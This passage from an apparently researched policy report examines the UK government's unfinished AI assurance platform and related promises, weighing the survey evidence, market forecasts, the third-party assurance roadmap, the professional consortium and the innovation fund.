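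Small businesses have asked for more than this. FSB published a report on AI, *The Confidence Code*, in July 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Burnham Government's AI reset must build trust among small firms, FSB says* (2026). FSB found that 92% of small firms were worried about issues such as data security, copyright and liability. It called for a government-backed certification scheme named "Responsible AI Essentials", according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government’s AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*.

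That is close to what DSIT proposed in 2024 and has the same name, but it adds a certificate. CyberSmart reported that FSB wants self-assessment backed by an independent audit, which would deal with firms ticking "yes" to everything. An audit would also cost more, and cost is one reason so few small firms hold Cyber Essentials.

Others have started to offer their own help. Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) describes a free charter, released in November 2026, to help SMEs manage the risks of AI.

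### The Terminology Tool

A British firm that sells "AI assurance" may have an American customer who is looking for "AI risk management". The two overlap heavily, but the UK government uses the first term and NIST built its framework around the second. Usage also varies within Britain. In interviews for the market report, business leaders working on self-driving vehicles tended to talk about "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, those in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI", and those in finance preferred "risk management" and "governance".

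DSIT planned the Terminology Tool to define the main terms used in the UK and abroad and show how they relate to one another. It did not expect everyone to adopt the same vocabulary. It had begun work with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, starting with British and American terms because the US has the largest AI market. Later it hoped to add other countries and make the tool a worldwide reference. (In the market report DSIT managed to give NIST two different names, both slightly wrong, which rather supports the case for a glossary.)

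The evidence that terminology was holding businesses back is modest. It comes from a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, who cited these barriers to understanding and using the language of AI assurance:

- no standard international terminology (31%)
- no clear definitions in the UK (26%)
- limited understanding of assurance within their own organisation (26%)
- no standard UK terminology (25%)
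- inconsistent use of definitions in the UK (25%).

Fewer than a third of respondents chose the most common answer. DSIT also cited the 43% of firms that felt they had a limited understanding of both British and foreign approaches to regulation, but a firm can know the terminology without understanding how regulation works.

It is unclear whether DSIT finished the tool. It gave no deadline in 2024 and did not mention the tool in the 2025 roadmap.

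### Guidance for financial services

DSIT's promised guide for financial services, like its recruitment guide, was meant for readers without technical knowledge, including those at organisations with no overall AI strategy. Finance was a sensible choice because the sector was already an important source of customers for specialist assurance firms, although its managers seldom used the word "assurance".

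It is also unclear whether DSIT published this guide. By February 2026 DSIT was saying only that there "may be value in exploring" sector-specific guidance to go with its future advice on governance, which suggests that no series was under way. Financial firms do now have examples of good and poor practice from their own regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, draws these examples from its supervision of firms and its schemes for testing AI.

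### Status of each promise in early December 2026

| Promise | Date of promise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Essentials toolkit | 6 November 2024 | No finished tool found; DSIT dropped the only one it had named |
| AIME | 6 November 2024 | Dropped on 6 February 2026; only the draft questionnaire was published |
| AIME in government procurement | 6 November 2024, for the "medium term" | Dropped on 6 February 2026 |
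| Terminology Tool | 6 November 2024, with no deadline | Unclear; work had begun by November 2024 |
| Financial services guidance | 6 November 2024, for "the near future" | Unclear; the FCA published its own examples in October 2026 |
| Simpler governance guidance for SMEs | 6 February 2026, with no deadline | None found |

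## How was the platform meant to build trust and enlarge the assurance market?

DSIT believed that many firms did not buy assurance because they did not understand the risks of AI or know what assurance was. If the platform explained both in one place and pointed firms to good practice, DSIT expected more of them to pay for assurance, the companies selling it to grow, and the public to have more reason to trust AI. DSIT made each step of this argument in its 2024 market report, but with much better evidence for some steps than for others.

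The platform was the only action DSIT listed for raising demand. To increase supply, DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance and joint research with the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The Terminology Tool was meant to make assurance "interoperable", meaning that a foreign customer could understand and accept a check carried out in Britain.

DSIT drew on four pieces of commissioned research:

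- an economic analysis of the assurance market, by the consultancy Frontier Economics
- the online survey of 1,347 business leaders, by DG Cities
- interviews with 30 senior business leaders, also by DG Cities
- focus groups with 35 members of the public, by the research company Thinks.

### Did firms lack information?

Only 44% of the business leaders said they felt comfortable showing that their organisation's AI systems comply with existing UK regulations. Limited understanding of assurance was among the biggest obstacles they named. This is the best evidence for the platform, but the question was about legal compliance, and someone who is uneasy about the law may not want to hire an auditor.

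The survey also covered familiarity with particular methods.

| Method | Share of respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards | 37% |
| Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 35% |

The best-known methods are much older than modern AI. A manager may know about risk assessment from checking a warehouse for trip hazards, so the 98% figure is weak evidence that firms can assess an AI system. The low figures for model cards and red teaming seem to show a gap in knowledge that a good guide could fill. But neither method has its own label among the 11 techniques in the Portfolio, so the platform's existing material offered little on the methods firms knew least about.

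DSIT said startups and SMEs had the most trouble but gave no separate figure for them. The claim is still plausible, and the difficulty some small firms later had with AIME's questions supports it.

### Would informed firms have bought assurance?

The evidence here is weaker. Frontier found that most firms seeking assurance wanted to protect their reputations. DSIT took this to mean that they might not appreciate assurance's other benefits. But the firms may have understood those benefits and not thought them worth paying for. DSIT acknowledged that consumers' buying decisions don't give businesses a clear signal about which AI risks matter. The kitchen firm's rejected applicants will probably never learn how its CV screener scored them, so an unfair screener might do the firm little harm. The firm's manager could therefore read everything on the platform and still decide against an audit.

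Firms seem more likely to buy assurance when someone else demands proof. DSIT cited research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, suggesting that more British customers were seeking assurance with the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law in mind. Demand was strongest in sectors such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where checks were already routine. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reported growing demand from investors, insurers and procurement teams. DSIT had also planned to use procurement to increase demand, through AIME, but gave that up when it dropped the tool.

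Frontier's own list of obstacles goes well beyond ignorance. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* names four:

- information asymmetries: for example, a buyer can't tell a good auditor from a bad one
- positive externalities: the firm pays for an audit, but much of the benefit goes to other people, such as job applicants
- uncertainty about the AI market
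- coordination failure: for example, auditors wait for standards while the people writing standards wait to see what auditors do.

A website could help with the first of these and perhaps a little with the last. It would not change who pays for an audit and who benefits. Raising awareness was one of five policy areas Frontier identified. The others were incentives to use assurance, accreditation schemes, support for research and development, and consortiums.

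### Would people have trusted AI more?

Participants in Thinks's focus groups often did not want to understand assurance in depth. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation, or a certificate or kitemark (a quality mark on products that have passed independent tests). They wanted more information only where the stakes were high. The groups were too small to show how common any opinion is, but they help show how people decide what to trust.

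Participants also felt that assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a developer with a profit to make. "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff," one woman said.

The platform would have offered unendorsed case studies and a self-assessment, but no quality mark or independent checker. It could still have increased public trust indirectly by leading more firms to hire independent assurers, but only if enough good assurers existed.

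DSIT itself had doubts about the quality of the assurance on sale. AI developers were the largest group of suppliers, at 225 of the 524 firms, partly because they had access to their own systems. Outside assurers often lacked that access. Technical standards were unfinished, so assurers had no clear benchmark to measure against. Nobody was checking whether the products on sale worked.

DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could lead to harm. The share of harmful tools may be lower, since a tool can mention a bad metric without relying on it. But the plan was to gather existing tools in one place and send inexperienced buyers to them, so without some quality control the platform could have increased sales of bad assurance along with good.

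There is still a decent case for the platform. A guide costs much less than an inspection regime, and a firm that learns to run its own checks benefits even if it never pays for outside ones. The low awareness of Cyber Essentials shows that certification also needs publicity. Information was probably necessary for the market DSIT wanted, but on this evidence it was not enough.

### How large was the market?

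The market report put the UK market at £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is roughly firms' sales minus what they spend on goods and services from others. An estimated 524 firms employed 12,572 people in assurance. They were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house.

An earlier government study had found 17 specialists, so the number seems to have grown about fivefold in two years without any platform. Some of that growth could come from differences in how specialists were counted in the two studies.

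DSIT gave the figure of 524 in the foreword to its 2025 roadmap, but wrote in the introduction that its 2024 research had identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms". It did not explain the difference. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so DSIT can't have reached that figure just by leaving some of them out. Most likely, 524 counts every firm supplying assurance in the UK, including foreign companies, while 161 counts only those based in the UK.

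### What do the forecasts show?

| Forecast | Measure | Growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion by 2035 (2024 market report) | GVA | About 18% a year | Growth continues at the rate of the previous five years |
| £18.8 billion by 2035 (2025 roadmap) | GVA | About 30% a year | Barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed |

Peter Kyle wrote in the market report's foreword that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". But in the body of the report, DSIT expected the market to reach that figure on past growth alone, "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". Frontier Economics, which made the forecast, describes it the same way as DSIT.

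The two statements are barely compatible, because government action might push the market beyond £6.53 billion. But readers could easily take the foreword to mean that the whole increase depended on the government. techUK (2024) told its members that the market could grow to over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed", and DSIT, in the title of its press release, described trust in AI as "unlocking" the money. The forecast is closer to an estimate of what would happen without government action, so it can't be used to measure the platform's effect.

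Five years is also a short record for projecting eleven more, particularly in such a young industry. Researchers at Imperial College London date the analysis to May 2024, so it was already a little old when DSIT published it. DSIT supported its optimism by predicting that the UK's AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, more than five times the $184 billion it gave for the entire world in 2024.

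Frontier's estimate of unmet demand is more relevant to the platform. Frontier estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the industry's turnover. This suggests there was room to increase demand, but the range is very wide, and DSIT did not estimate how much of the gap better information would close.

The £18.8 billion forecast has less to do with the platform because it depends on businesses adopting AI in general. DSIT gave no working for it in the roadmap and was inconsistent about whether the figure was a minimum or a maximum. In the roadmap, DSIT wrote that the market could reach "over" £18.8 billion, but in a statement to Parliament on the same day, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), it wrote that the market could be worth "as much as" that.

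The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, projected a similar figure of almost £18 billion by 2030. This does not corroborate DSIT's forecast, because it is a figure for annual revenue, which is larger than GVA, and it assumes that British companies win 8.5% of a world market in assurance technology.

### The turn to supply

DSIT published its third-party assurance roadmap on 3 September 2025, eight months late. It does not mention the platform anywhere in the document. The roadmap was always going to be about supply, so the omission alone proves little. But DSIT published no matching plan for demand, and its new commitments after that were mostly about the people and methods behind assurance.

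The roadmap identified problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. On quality, DSIT considered three approaches:

- certifying or registering individual assurance professionals
- certifying the processes they use, such as a method of bias audit
- accrediting whole firms.

DSIT chose to start with individuals. It thought the market was too young for the other two options, since few suitable standards existed and certifying a process might imply that experts agreed on it when they did not. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a survey about an international scheme for certifying cyber security products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

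DSIT put the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so even the new plan would not produce the kind of mark the focus groups looked for. A register of qualified auditors would help the kitchen firm's manager choose one, but her applicants would see no mark on the CV screener.

Working with the Alan Turing Institute, DSIT had found that assurance firms trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. It also noted that some assurance needs full access to a system's inner workings while some needs only documents, and that customers often worry about revealing commercial secrets. It gave the problems of skills and access to information to a new consortium, and promised an £11 million fund for innovation.

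#### The consortium

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, Emma McGuigan chairs it, and its founding members include the British Standards Institution, the national accreditation service UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. techUK leads an advisory group for industry, as it announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

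BCS expects the first year to produce the skills framework, the code of ethics, the work on access to information, a process for registering practitioners, and recommendations on data standards and how the profession should grow. In September 2026, techUK described the first three as under way.

BCS has an interest in the outcome. It had already called for assurance professionals to be registered, and it welcomed the roadmap as reflecting its members' "long-standing recommendations". A professional body is a natural choice to design a profession, but it is also likely to favour registration over other ways of improving quality.

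#### The innovation fund

DSIT said the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. Before that, in January 2026, it awarded NPL a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT to run a new Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). DSIT held no competition for the contract and justified this by saying in a notice that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

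NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that it forms part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the fund. But the contract notices don't mention the fund, so DSIT may have found some of the money elsewhere. NPL may also pass some of it on, since its programme for the launch, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, promised details of "future funding and support opportunities".

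The fund has made no known awards to assurance companies. The OECD's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed it as active in July but named no recipients. In September, techUK still described it as about to open for applications.

The centre was also at an early stage. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a post on his technology policy blog, Crick (2026) reported that NPL was collecting evidence until 9 October to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November. The government's speaker was to be Catherine Page, who leads on AI adoption at the new business department. That choice makes it a little more likely that assurance policy went there when DSIT broke up. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who had led the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's assurance work, was also on the programme, but as director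 of AI assurance at Frontier Economics.

### What outsiders think is missing

Outside observers mostly agree with DSIT that the supply of AI assurance needs improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described existing assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In September 2026, techUK listed gaps that included the lack of an agreed set of competencies, clear career paths, a professional body, and common benchmarks that would let customers compare providers' claims. The consortium and the measurement centre address these gaps fairly directly.

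Demand also remains a problem. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article about research by Imperial and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, reported that both supply and demand were limited in that sector. Defence buyers have unusually strong reasons to check their AI, so weak demand there is a bad sign for the rest of the economy.

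The Social Market Foundation proposed a stronger remedy, a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards in coordination with the EU and the US. It also wanted £10 million of seed funding for companies developing assurance technology, and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. Mandatory standards would create demand much more reliably than a website. But they would also impose costs on small firms, and if they took effect before good assurers and tests existed, firms would have to buy whatever assurance was available.

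The Federation of Small Businesses' call for model cards is more modest. The cards would fill a gap in the consortium's work on access to information, which covers what professional assurers need to see but not customers like the kitchen firm's manager. She might need help reading them, since most of the business leaders in DSIT's survey were unfamiliar with model cards.
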